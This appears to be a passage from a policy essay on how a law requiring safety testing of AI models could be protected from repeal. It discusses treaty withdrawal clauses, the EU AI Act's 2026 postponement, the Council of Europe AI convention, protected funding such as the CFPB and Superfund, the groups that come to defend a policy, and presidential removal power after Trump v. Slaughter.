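The drafters of an AI treaty could leave out the exit clause for the same reason, but cautious governments might then refuse to join. Most treaties allow exit on fairly short notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, requires a year. The United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice on a year's notice, in November 2020 and January 2026, and rejoined in between.

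The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, has a much stronger clause. A country can leave on a year's notice, but investments made before it left keep their protection for another 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016. The British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim the following year over Italy's refusal to let it drill near the coast, and in 2022 arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to the 20-year clause. Britain and the EU left in 2025, so existing investments there keep their protection until 2045.

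An AI treaty could borrow this clause to keep the testing duty in force for 20 years after a country withdraws. But the original clause works because investors can bring claims themselves and collect money. Members of the public would need a similar right to enforce the testing duty, and governments have rarely given one to anyone but investors. Like a compensation contract, such a clause may be more useful to developers who want protection from new rules than to the public.

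In the United States, withdrawing from a treaty may not require a vote in Congress. President Carter gave notice in December 1978 that he would end a defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued because he had not asked for the Senate's approval. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but the justices did not agree on a reason. Four thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not answer. Justice Powell thought the suit came too early, because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president.

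Congress has since tried to restrict treaty withdrawals before a president acts. A 2019 law required 120 days' warning to Congress before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional. The United States left the treaty that November.

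A provision in the defence authorisation law of December 2023 goes further. It forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without either the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress, and it bars spending on an unauthorised withdrawal. This probably satisfies Powell's objection, but someone would still need the right to sue, and a court would have to reject the Justice Department's view of presidential power. Congress could copy the provision for an AI treaty. That would restrain a hostile president while Congress still supported testing, but a hostile Congress could authorise withdrawal by an ordinary Act.

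### How often governments leave

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or roughly 26 a year. Withdrawal is thus a normal part of diplomacy, though countries kept far more treaty memberships than they gave up. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas counted only departures from international organisations and found about 200 from 493 organisations since 1945.

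Countries mostly join treaties they already intend to follow, and a government that loses interest can stop complying without leaving, so low rates of exit don't show that treaties constrain unwilling governments. The historical rates may also be a poor guide to what the United States will do. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in a single memorandum, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate had approved in 1992.

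### A law that one country cannot repeal

The European Union is the strongest example of a treaty arrangement that binds national legislatures, because courts in its 27 member states enforce EU law against their own parliaments. This practice began with a dispute over Italy's nationalisation of its electricity industry in 1962. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who owned shares in one of the old companies, refused to pay his bill from the new one, arguing that the nationalisation violated the treaty founding the European Economic Community. Italy replied that under the last-in-time rule, its judges had to apply the nationalisation law because it was newer than the treaty.

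The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). It held that the member states had limited their sovereign rights when they created the Community, and that no later national law could override Community law. In *Simmenthal* (1978) it told national judges to set aside a conflicting statute without waiting for their parliament to repeal it. The House of Lords did this in *Factortame*.

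If the example Act were an EU regulation, it would apply directly in every member state, and a French or Polish statute abolishing the tests would have no effect in court. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could also take the government to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges, and the Commission later deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Some national constitutional courts, including Germany's, reserve the right to refuse EU law in extreme cases, but a rule about testing software is unlikely to be such a case.

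The EU itself can change its laws much more easily. The Commission has to propose the change, and the European Parliament can normally pass it by a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, where national governments vote, it needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. It does not need the unanimous consent required to amend the EU's founding treaties.

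### How the EU postponed its AI Act

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, but its duties were due to start in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose among job applicants or as safety components in medical devices. The duties for hiring systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them.

Its main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

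The Commission wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, with a latest date for each kind of system. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and their negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* ("EU Parliament and Council agree on looser duties for industry"), reported it as a softening of the law. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June.

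The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties on systems for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, gives the delays as 16 and 12 months and records that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun. The amendment process took just over eight months.

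The deadline had helped the people who wanted delay. If legislators had done nothing, companies would have had to meet requirements that nobody had yet translated into technical standards, so even supporters of the Act had a reason to vote for postponement. Late standards and missing authorities had made the original date hard to defend, even though no government had repealed anything. The same argument may return, because by October 2026 the parliament's researchers could find only one published standard.

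The amendment also strengthened parts of the Act. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that it banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also clarified and expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But it weakened one duty that was already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair if the postponed duties begin on their new dates, but another postponement would make the change substantial.

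The part of the AI Act most similar to the example Act kept its timetable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. The definition is therefore easier to update or weaken than the basic duty.

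### Britain's exit

A member state that can't persuade the others to change EU law can leave. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets it do so two years after giving notice, or earlier or later by agreement. Britain voted to leave in June 2016 by 52 per cent to 48. Ministers wanted to give notice on their own authority, but the Supreme Court held in *Miller* (2017) that they needed an Act of Parliament, because leaving would remove rights that the European Communities Act 1972 had brought into domestic law. Parliament passed one within weeks. Britain left on 31 January 2020 and stopped following most EU rules at the end of that year.

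A member state can escape a single EU law only by leaving the Union, so membership protects the AI Act far better than a separate AI treaty could. No government is likely to give up the single market to stop testing models. But a country that leaves for other reasons, such as immigration or control over its own laws, removes that protection from every EU rule at once.

Most EU rules stayed in force in Britain after it left. Repealing the 1972 Act would have left gaps across the statute book, so Parliament turned existing EU law into domestic law. In 2022 the government proposed that most of this law should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved it. Officials kept finding more of it, businesses complained of uncertainty, and in May 2023 the government settled for revoking about 600 listed measures. If Britain had inherited an EU duty to test AI models, that duty would quite possibly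 still be in force, but any Parliament could now repeal it by an ordinary vote.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties to the treaty must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

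Two of its provisions would suit the example Act. Parties must adopt measures to manage the risks of AI, including by requiring tests before a system's first use "where appropriate". They must also have an oversight body that works independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do its job. The second provision would be more useful to the Act's supporters, because a majority that kept the regulator but cut most of its staff would arguably break the convention, though not domestic law.

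But nobody could do much about the breach. The convention has no court of its own, and its parties settle disputes mainly by negotiation and report to a conference of their representatives. A party can leave on about three months' notice, so a new government could withdraw within months of taking office.

The convention also needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including Britain and the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

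When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies by implementing the AI Act. Within two months it had signed the amendment that postponed much of that Act. The convention could still have more effect in the EU than elsewhere, because international agreements bind the EU's institutions and rank above its ordinary legislation. Once the convention is in force, someone could argue that repealing the AI Act without a replacement was unlawful. A serious obstacle to that argument is that the Court of Justice strikes down EU laws for conflicting with a treaty only if the treaty provision is clear and unconditional, and a provision qualified by "where appropriate" does not meet that test.

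If the United States ratified the convention, Congress could still repeal the example Act by a simple majority. Opponents could say that the repeal broke an international commitment, and a court might read an ambiguous later law in the Act's favour.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain is proposing an agreement, the Manchester Compact, that it wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept away from bad actors.

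The third aim is close to the example Act's testing duty, but the announcement of 30 November doesn't specify whether the Compact would be legally binding. The G20 usually works through joint statements agreed by consensus, and a government can abandon such a statement without giving notice. Consensus also gives the least willing member more influence. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("A 'coalition of the willing' on AI"), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable.

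A non-binding Compact could still help the example Act. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If several countries adopted the same tests, a developer would gain less from repeal in any one of them, because it would still have to pass the tests to sell in the others. The regulator could also use the shared standards to update its methods without asking Congress to amend the Act.

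The Compact may delay domestic AI legislation in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, although it faces pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Parliament can pass a statute that takes effect before a treaty does, but British courts cannot enforce a treaty until a statute implements it. If ministers wait for the Compact and the talks run past 2027, Britain will still have no testing duty at the end of that year.

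## Trust funds and money outside the annual budget

Even if a law or treaty firmly requires AI tests, someone has to pay the testers, and that usually takes a new vote every year. The US Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that permits an agency to spend public money, and Congress passes many of them one year at a time. If the example Act leaves the regulator's budget to this process, opponents can refuse to pass next year's appropriation, and the testing will stop when the money runs out, even though the Act is still in force.

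### Ways to fund an agency

A permanent appropriation makes money available every year until Congress changes the law. The government pays interest on its debt this way. Congress can also earmark a tax for a particular purpose, let an agency charge fees to the companies it regulates, or hand over a lump sum as an endowment.

Collecting money and spending it require separate permission, and drafters sometimes secure only the first. From 1983, nuclear power companies paid a fee into a fund for a permanent waste site, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. Congress stopped funding the planned site in Nevada, and the country has no permanent site even though the fund holds more than $40 billion. In 2013 a federal appeals court told the energy secretary to propose cutting the fee to zero.

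The table runs from the money that opponents can most easily cut off to the money that is hardest to reach.

| Type of funding | What opponents must do to stop it |
|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Refuse to pass the next one |
| Tax or fee with an expiry date | Wait for the date and block renewal |
| Several years' money granted in advance | Pass a law cancelling it, which takes 51 senators if the president proposes it |
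| Tax or fee with no expiry date that the agency can spend without further votes, or a permanent appropriation | Pass a law, which takes 60 senators, or 51 through reconciliation |
| Endowment owned by a private body | Pass a law taking the money, and probably pay compensation |

Congress used to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead, to protect it from political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump proposed cancelling $1.1 billion that Congress had already approved for it. Under a 1974 law, senators can't filibuster a bill that carries out such a proposal, and the Senate passed this bill in July by 51 votes to 48.

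Congress would have to put $5 billion into an endowment at the start for it to produce $200 million a year at a 4 per cent return. A private body that owned the money would be fairly safe from later majorities, but it couldn't order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. If a public regulator owned the money, Congress could take it back by ordinary law.

### What a federal trust fund contains

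In a private trust, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. The beneficiaries can sue if the trustee misuses it, and the person who set up the trust often can't take the property back. A federal trust fund is usually an account in the government's books that Congress has called a trust fund. The government owns the money, and Congress can change the taxes that feed the account or the payments from it.

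When the account takes in more than it spends, the Treasury borrows the surplus for other uses and credits the account with government bonds. The balance therefore shows how much the programme may spend without new permission from Congress. The Treasury has to use other revenue or borrow again to turn the bonds into cash.

Social Security has the best-known trust funds. In 1941 Luther Gulick, an expert on public administration, suggested to President Roosevelt that funding pensions with a payroll tax had been a mistake. Roosevelt conceded the economic argument but said the taxes were "politics all the way through". He wanted workers' contributions to give them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions.

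The Supreme Court rejected the legal part of this claim in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes from 1936 to 1955. In 1956 the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. A 1954 law ended the pensions of people deported on that ground, so Nestor lost his $55.60 a month.

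The court upheld the law by five votes to four. It held that Nestor's contributions had not bought him a pension the way premiums buy an annuity, and that he had no "accrued property rights" in future payments. When Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, it had reserved the power to alter or repeal any part of it. The court said the Constitution protected Nestor only against a change with no rational justification.

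Congress used this power on a much larger scale in 1983, when it raised the normal retirement age in stages from 65 to 67 and began taxing some pensions. The main fund was months from running out, and legislators of both parties could present the cuts as a rescue. The moral and political rights Roosevelt mentioned haven't prevented cuts, but they have made abolition very unattractive.

In *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000), the political scientist Eric Patashnik treats trust funds as commitments that politicians make on behalf of their successors. People who have paid an earmarked tax feel entitled to what it was meant to buy and plan their lives around it, so a later politician who breaks the promise can expect to suffer politically.

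If that is right, the name of the account matters less than who pays and who benefits. People who pay into Social Security later draw pensions from it. Under the example Act, developers would pay for the tests, and the public would benefit from the accidents they prevented. Few voters would feel that they had paid for the tests or notice the benefit. Superfund, the pollution programme, has much the same problem.

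### How Superfund lost its taxes

Congress created Superfund in 1980 to clean up sites contaminated with hazardous waste. The companies responsible for a site had to pay for its cleanup. If they had disappeared or gone bankrupt, the money came largely from a trust fund funded by taxes on oil and chemicals, and later by a tax on large companies' profits.

The taxes were due to expire on 31 December 1995. Republicans had taken control of Congress that January, and many of them wanted to change the rules on who paid for cleanups before they renewed the taxes. President Clinton kept asking for renewal. The two sides failed to agree, so the taxes lapsed. The companies that paid them didn't have to win a vote to abolish them, which is the danger Madison saw in expiry dates.

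The fund still had about $3.8 billion available in 1996, but by the autumn of 2003 Congress had committed all the money left in it. Taxpayers in general then paid most of the cost, and the programme shrank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that annual appropriations for Superfund fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, after adjusting for inflation.

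Congress restored the chemical taxes in 2021, through 2031, and restored the oil tax in 2022 with no expiry date. It also let the Environmental Protection Agency spend the revenue without an annual vote. For 2024, it cut Superfund's annual appropriation from about $1.28 billion to $538 million and expected the taxes to make up the difference. An earmarked tax may therefore add less to an agency's budget than it raises, because legislators can cut the annual appropriation to offset it.

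### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises lenders and other financial companies. Its funding had no expiry date and required no annual vote, so it is a test of whether stronger protection from later legislatures works better.

Congress created the CFPB in 2010, after the financial crisis. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the bureau's director determines how much it reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must then transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap. Congress also barred its own appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers. It had concluded that unreliable budgets were one reason regulators had been slow to act on abusive mortgages before the crisis.

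Payday lenders argued that this arrangement was unconstitutional because Congress had given up its control over spending. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it. The decision should protect a similar clause in the example Act from the same challenge, but a later Congress could still change it.

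Congress did so the following year. The cap had been 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. Senate Republicans first tried to reduce it to zero in a reconciliation bill, but the parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule. They settled for 6.5 per cent, which cut the most the CFPB could receive by almost half, from about $820 million a year to about $445 million. The bill passed the Senate in July 2025 by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

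### The director who would not ask for money

The CFPB's own head posed a greater danger. In February 2025 President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, also the bureau's acting director. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the coming quarter and said the bureau could operate on its reserves. In October he said on a podcast that he was working to close the bureau. By November the reserves were running low, and he again declined to request money, this time saying that the Federal Reserve had none it could lawfully give.

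He relied on a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law. In the memo, the office defined "combined earnings" as profits, meaning revenue minus interest payments. After interest rates rose in 2022, the Federal Reserve began paying out more than it took in, largely because it pays interest to banks that keep money with it. The office concluded that the Federal Reserve had no profits and so could transfer nothing. Vought asked Congress for the money instead, which would have forced the bureau back into the annual budget process that its founders had designed it to avoid. According to Fortune (2025), the theory had circulated among conservative lawyers since the Federal Reserve began losing money, but nobody had tested it in court.

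Judge Amy Berman Jackson in Washington rejected it on 30 December 2025. She had already ordered the government not to dismantle the bureau, and she ruled that the order required Vought to request enough money to keep it running. In January he requested $145 million to fund the bureau through March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*.

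Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California reached the same conclusion on 13 March 2026, in a case brought by three non-profit organisations. The government argued that the statute required the Federal Reserve to transfer money but didn't require the director to ask for it. Davila answered that the director must carry out the bureau's duties and so must ensure that it can pay for them. He also found that the director had no authority to decide what the Federal Reserve had earned. He read "combined earnings" as revenue, reasoning that the Federal Reserve isn't run for profit and had kept funding the CFPB while it was making losses.

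The dispute over "earnings" is closer than the other two, because dictionaries support reading the word as either revenue or profit, and Davila found little help in the rest of the statute. *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, argues that the revenue reading creates a serious problem under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. That seems doubtful after the 2024 decision, since revenue identifies a source of money as clearly as profit does.

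The memo's definition would also have made the bureau's funding erratic. In January 2026 the government told Davila's court that the Federal Reserve was profitable again by the memo's measure, citing a fall in the Fed's accumulated shortfall from $243.8 billion to $243.7 billion. Under that definition, the bureau could lose its funding whenever high interest rates pushed the Fed back into loss.

A third judge, in Oregon, ruled against the government on 25 September 2026. According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit*, the court held that refusing to request money was unlawful and violated the separation of powers. The government had already stopped refusing by then, and Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* calls the policy "now-suspended". The government could still appeal the ruling.

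The Federal Reserve is still the bureau's legal source of money, but the cap is little more than half what it was. Vought had also planned to dismiss more than 1,400 workers. *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (Berry, 2026) reports that in July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union to delay mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director. Vought left on 1 August. *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September a Senate committee sent the nomination of Johnson, a former deputy director, to the full Senate on a party-line vote.

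The court victories haven't restored the bureau's work. In June, Associated Press' *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent director* (2026) reported that the bureau had "largely been inoperable" since Trump returned to office. Guaranteed money pays for staff and offices, but it can't make a hostile director open investigations. Congress could also lower the cap again. In July, Vought urged a House committee to restrict the bureau's funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

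### A fee for the example Act

Suppose the regulator under the example Act needs $200 million a year. The drafters could require every large AI developer to pay a fee in proportion to its AI revenue, put the money into a separate fund, and let the regulator spend it without an annual vote. The fee should have no expiry date, since Superfund's taxes had one and lapsed when Congress didn't renew them.

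In light of the CFPB's experience, the Act should also fix the total in advance, at $200 million adjusted for inflation, and require the Treasury to collect and transfer it every quarter whether or not the regulator's head asks for it. The regulator should keep a year's spending in reserve in case of a dispute over the transfers. Congress could still repeal this funding guarantee, unlike the one for California's privacy agency, which only voters can remove.

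A hostile majority's simplest move would be to cap the fee. Cutting it from $200 million to $50 million changes both revenue and spending, so it would probably qualify for reconciliation and need only 51 Senate votes. The Act would still require testing, but the regulator could afford to test far fewer models.

Congress could also keep the fee but withhold some of the money from the regulator. A clause in an annual spending bill could limit the regulator to $50 million a year and leave the other $150 million in the fund, where it would make the federal deficit look smaller. Over about two decades, Congress withheld roughly $1 billion of the fees that inventors paid to the patent office. If it did the same here, developers could complain, with some justification, that they were paying for tests that weren't being done. Like the nuclear companies, they might then ask a court to stop the fee.

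A hostile president could leave the fee uncollected. The treasury secretary might say that the government can't separate a developer's AI revenue from its other income without new accounting rules, and then take years to write them. The drafters could make this harder by basing the fee on last year's figures until new ones are ready. They should also specify who may sue. State governments brought the Oregon case over the CFPB, and the example Act could expressly allow states to sue to make the Treasury collect the fee, provided they could show a concrete injury.

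The definition of who pays could also come to cover fewer developers. Suppose the Act charges only developers whose models exceed a threshold of computation, and five of equal size split a total of $200 million, paying $40 million each. If three of them learn to build equally capable models below the threshold, the other two will owe $100 million each and will have a strong reason to lobby for repeal. Charging by revenue avoids this, though developers might move revenue into other parts of their business.

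### When the regulator depends on the companies it tests

Even a fee that developers pay in full may weaken the regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, got most of its revenue from fees paid by the savings institutions it supervised, which could switch regulators by changing their type of licence. The largest, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue, which the office would have lost if the bank had switched. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over about five years, but the office took little forceful action before the bank collapsed in 2008. Banks with other regulators failed too, so the fees can't explain everything. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

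Drug companies' fees pay for most of the Food and Drug Administration's work reviewing new medicines, and the agency's authority to collect them expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. Faster reviews can help patients, but the arrangement gives companies a regular chance to bargain over how their regulator works. An AI regulator whose fees expired every five years would face the same pressure, probably from far fewer companies.

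The drafters can limit this dependence by giving the regulator no say over what each developer pays. A developer should owe the same amount whether its models pass or fail, and shouldn't be able to choose a different federal regulator. But if one company earns half the industry's revenue, it will supply half the regulator's income, and the regulator may hesitate to block a release that would bring in much of that company's revenue. The Act could limit any one developer's share to 20 per cent of the budget and make up the rest from general taxes. If the other developers paid what they owed before, the Treasury would have to provide $60 million of the $200 million budget. If Congress had to approve that money every year, opponents could stop it without repealing anything.

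## Agencies and the groups that defend them

Guaranteed funding did not keep the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau working under a director who wanted to close it. Laws that outlast hostile governments usually have defenders outside the government who would be worse off without the law and have the means to fight for it. A legislature that can't bind its successors may still be able to create such a group, and doing so is the most familiar kind of functional entrenchment.

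Levinson and Sachs write that a governing party can deliberately entrench itself by passing laws that strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. Unions mobilise voters and pay for campaigns, so a law that makes it easier to join one also helps the party that unions support. On the blog OnLabor, Sachs describes how white conservatives in the South did the reverse in the 1940s, using restrictive labour law to entrench themselves. Limits on damages in injury lawsuits have a similar side effect, because they reduce the income of trial lawyers, who give heavily to Democrats. Courts rarely object, because nearly every law helps somebody who will vote or donate, and a judge would have trouble distinguishing entrenchment from ordinary politics.

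In *Entrenchment* (2019), the sociologist Paul Starr studies how wealth and political power protect each other. One of his main cases is slavery in the United States. Slaveholders held enormous wealth in the people they enslaved and used it to dominate Southern politics. They then used their political power to protect slavery, and it took a civil war to end it. The process that protects pensions can therefore also protect something monstrous. It could also work against AI oversight, if developers and their investors grow rich under weak rules and spend some of the money on keeping them weak.

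### How a law acquires defenders

Political scientists call the wider process policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt, 2014) describes it as the way federal programmes alter the political arena in which people make policy. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguishes between the money and other resources a law distributes, which people can use to defend the law, and the law's effect on what people know and expect.

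A programme usually has beneficiaries before it has an organised group to defend it, and that group may take years to form. AARP, the American lobby for older people, was founded in 1958, 23 years after Congress passed the Social Security Act, and became one of Social Security's main defenders.

Companies that dislike a law may defend it once they have paid to comply. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the mercury that coal-fired power stations could emit, and parts of the industry fought the rule up to the Supreme Court. By 2018 the Trump administration was reconsidering the rule's legal basis, but the power companies' trade groups asked it to keep the limits. The companies had already spent more than $18 billion to meet them, and repeal would not have returned the money. In 2020 the agency withdrew the finding that justified the rule but kept the limits.

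The regulator hires specialists, and the companies it regulates hire people to deal with them. Universities start to train both. After a decade or so there is a profession whose members know the rules well, earn their living from them and can tell a legislator in detail what would go wrong without them. Other people decide when to retire or where to build a factory on the assumption that the law will continue.

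The groups that defend a program take time to form. Pierson illustrated this in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) by comparing Ronald Reagan with Margaret Thatcher. In 1981 Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early, and the Senate rejected it by 96 votes to 0. Four years later Thatcher's government proposed abolishing Britain's earnings-related state pension, and in 1986 it cut the scheme heavily. Social Security was almost fifty years old and paid pensions to tens of millions of people. The British scheme had started in 1978, so hardly anyone was drawing much from it yet. The comparison is imperfect because Thatcher controlled Parliament and Reagan did not control the House of Representatives, but the age of the two schemes probably explains a good part of the difference.

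### How a law acquires opponents

A law can mobilise its opponents by the same steps, and often faster. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare to cover very long hospital stays and expensive prescriptions. To pay for this, it charged better-off pensioners an extra tax of up to $800 each in the first year. Many of them already had similar cover from a former employer, and the bills came before most of the benefits. The House, which had passed the Act by 328 votes to 72, voted to repeal it by 360 to 66 in October 1989. The repeal became law that December.

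Patashnik, who also wrote the study of trust funds, describes such reactions in *Countermobilization* (2023). His earlier book, *Reforms at Risk* (2008), examines why some reforms last and others unravel. Congress stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978. Airlines then reorganised around large hub airports, new carriers entered, and soon few companies in the industry could have gone back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Businesses did not have to reorganise around the absence of those tax breaks, and later Congresses restored many of them.

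The airline case also shows that the groups defending an agency cannot always save it. Most of the big airlines wanted to keep the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected them from competition, but Congress closed it anyway.

Providing benefits does not guarantee that a law will survive either. Congress and the courts have removed or cut back several of the most important parts of the Affordable Care Act, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). Scheffler traces this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that helped the Act to pass but left it easier to dismantle. For example, unions disliked the tax on expensive employer health plans, so Congress put off its start until 2018. That gave opponents eight years to organise, while nobody came to depend on the revenue. Congress postponed the tax twice more and repealed it in December 2019, before anyone had paid it.

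An AI testing law might easily follow the same course. Its sponsors could win votes by delaying the first tests for three years, but developers would then have that time to lobby against the testing requirement before it had created any groups to defend it.

### Boards and the president's power to dismiss them

A legislature can also try to protect a regulator by making its leaders hard to replace. Congress has usually done this by putting a board in charge instead of one person, giving the members fixed terms that end in different years, and forbidding the president to dismiss them without a good reason.

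According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Federal Reserve's board has seven members with staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". One term ends every two years, so if nobody leaves early, a new president can fill two seats in four years and needs a second term to appoint a majority.

*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) was the legal basis for this arrangement at other agencies for ninety years. William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted his own people there and dismissed him in 1933, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the executor, reasoning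 that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's executive power.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statute's grounds for removal and said only that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

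Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court, and the court treated all three as executive. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old decision for decades in designing agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was "precisely the problem", because Congress could not acquire a power by using it for a long time.

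*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises Justice Sotomayor's dissent. She objected that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the founders disagreed about it. She also asked what would happen to lower officials and civil servants who exercise some executive power, a question the majority did not settle.

On the same day, the court protected the Federal Reserve by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. In *Trump v. Cook*, the majority held that she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, and that the limit on removing governors was constitutional. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the court relied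 on the First and Second Banks of the United States. The founding generation had kept those banks, which influenced the currency, largely outside political control. Not all four dissenters thought the protection was invalid. Justice Barrett, for one, objected mainly to deciding a question that the government had not raised, and saw "serious tension" with the other ruling.

The regulator in the example Act would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*. It would make rules for private companies and order them to hold back models, and its lawyers could cite no agency of the 1790s that did anything comparable. The president could therefore dismiss its whole board on the first day in office, whatever the Act said about terms. When the court finds such a clause invalid, it normally removes only that clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The regulator would keep all its powers, including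 the power to block a release, but the president would control it.

That changes the bargain for legislators who voted for the Act because they trusted an independent board. Justice Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to take power back from such agencies, since presidents seldom sign bills that reduce their own authority. In this respect the Act would be well entrenched, though not in the way its drafters intended.

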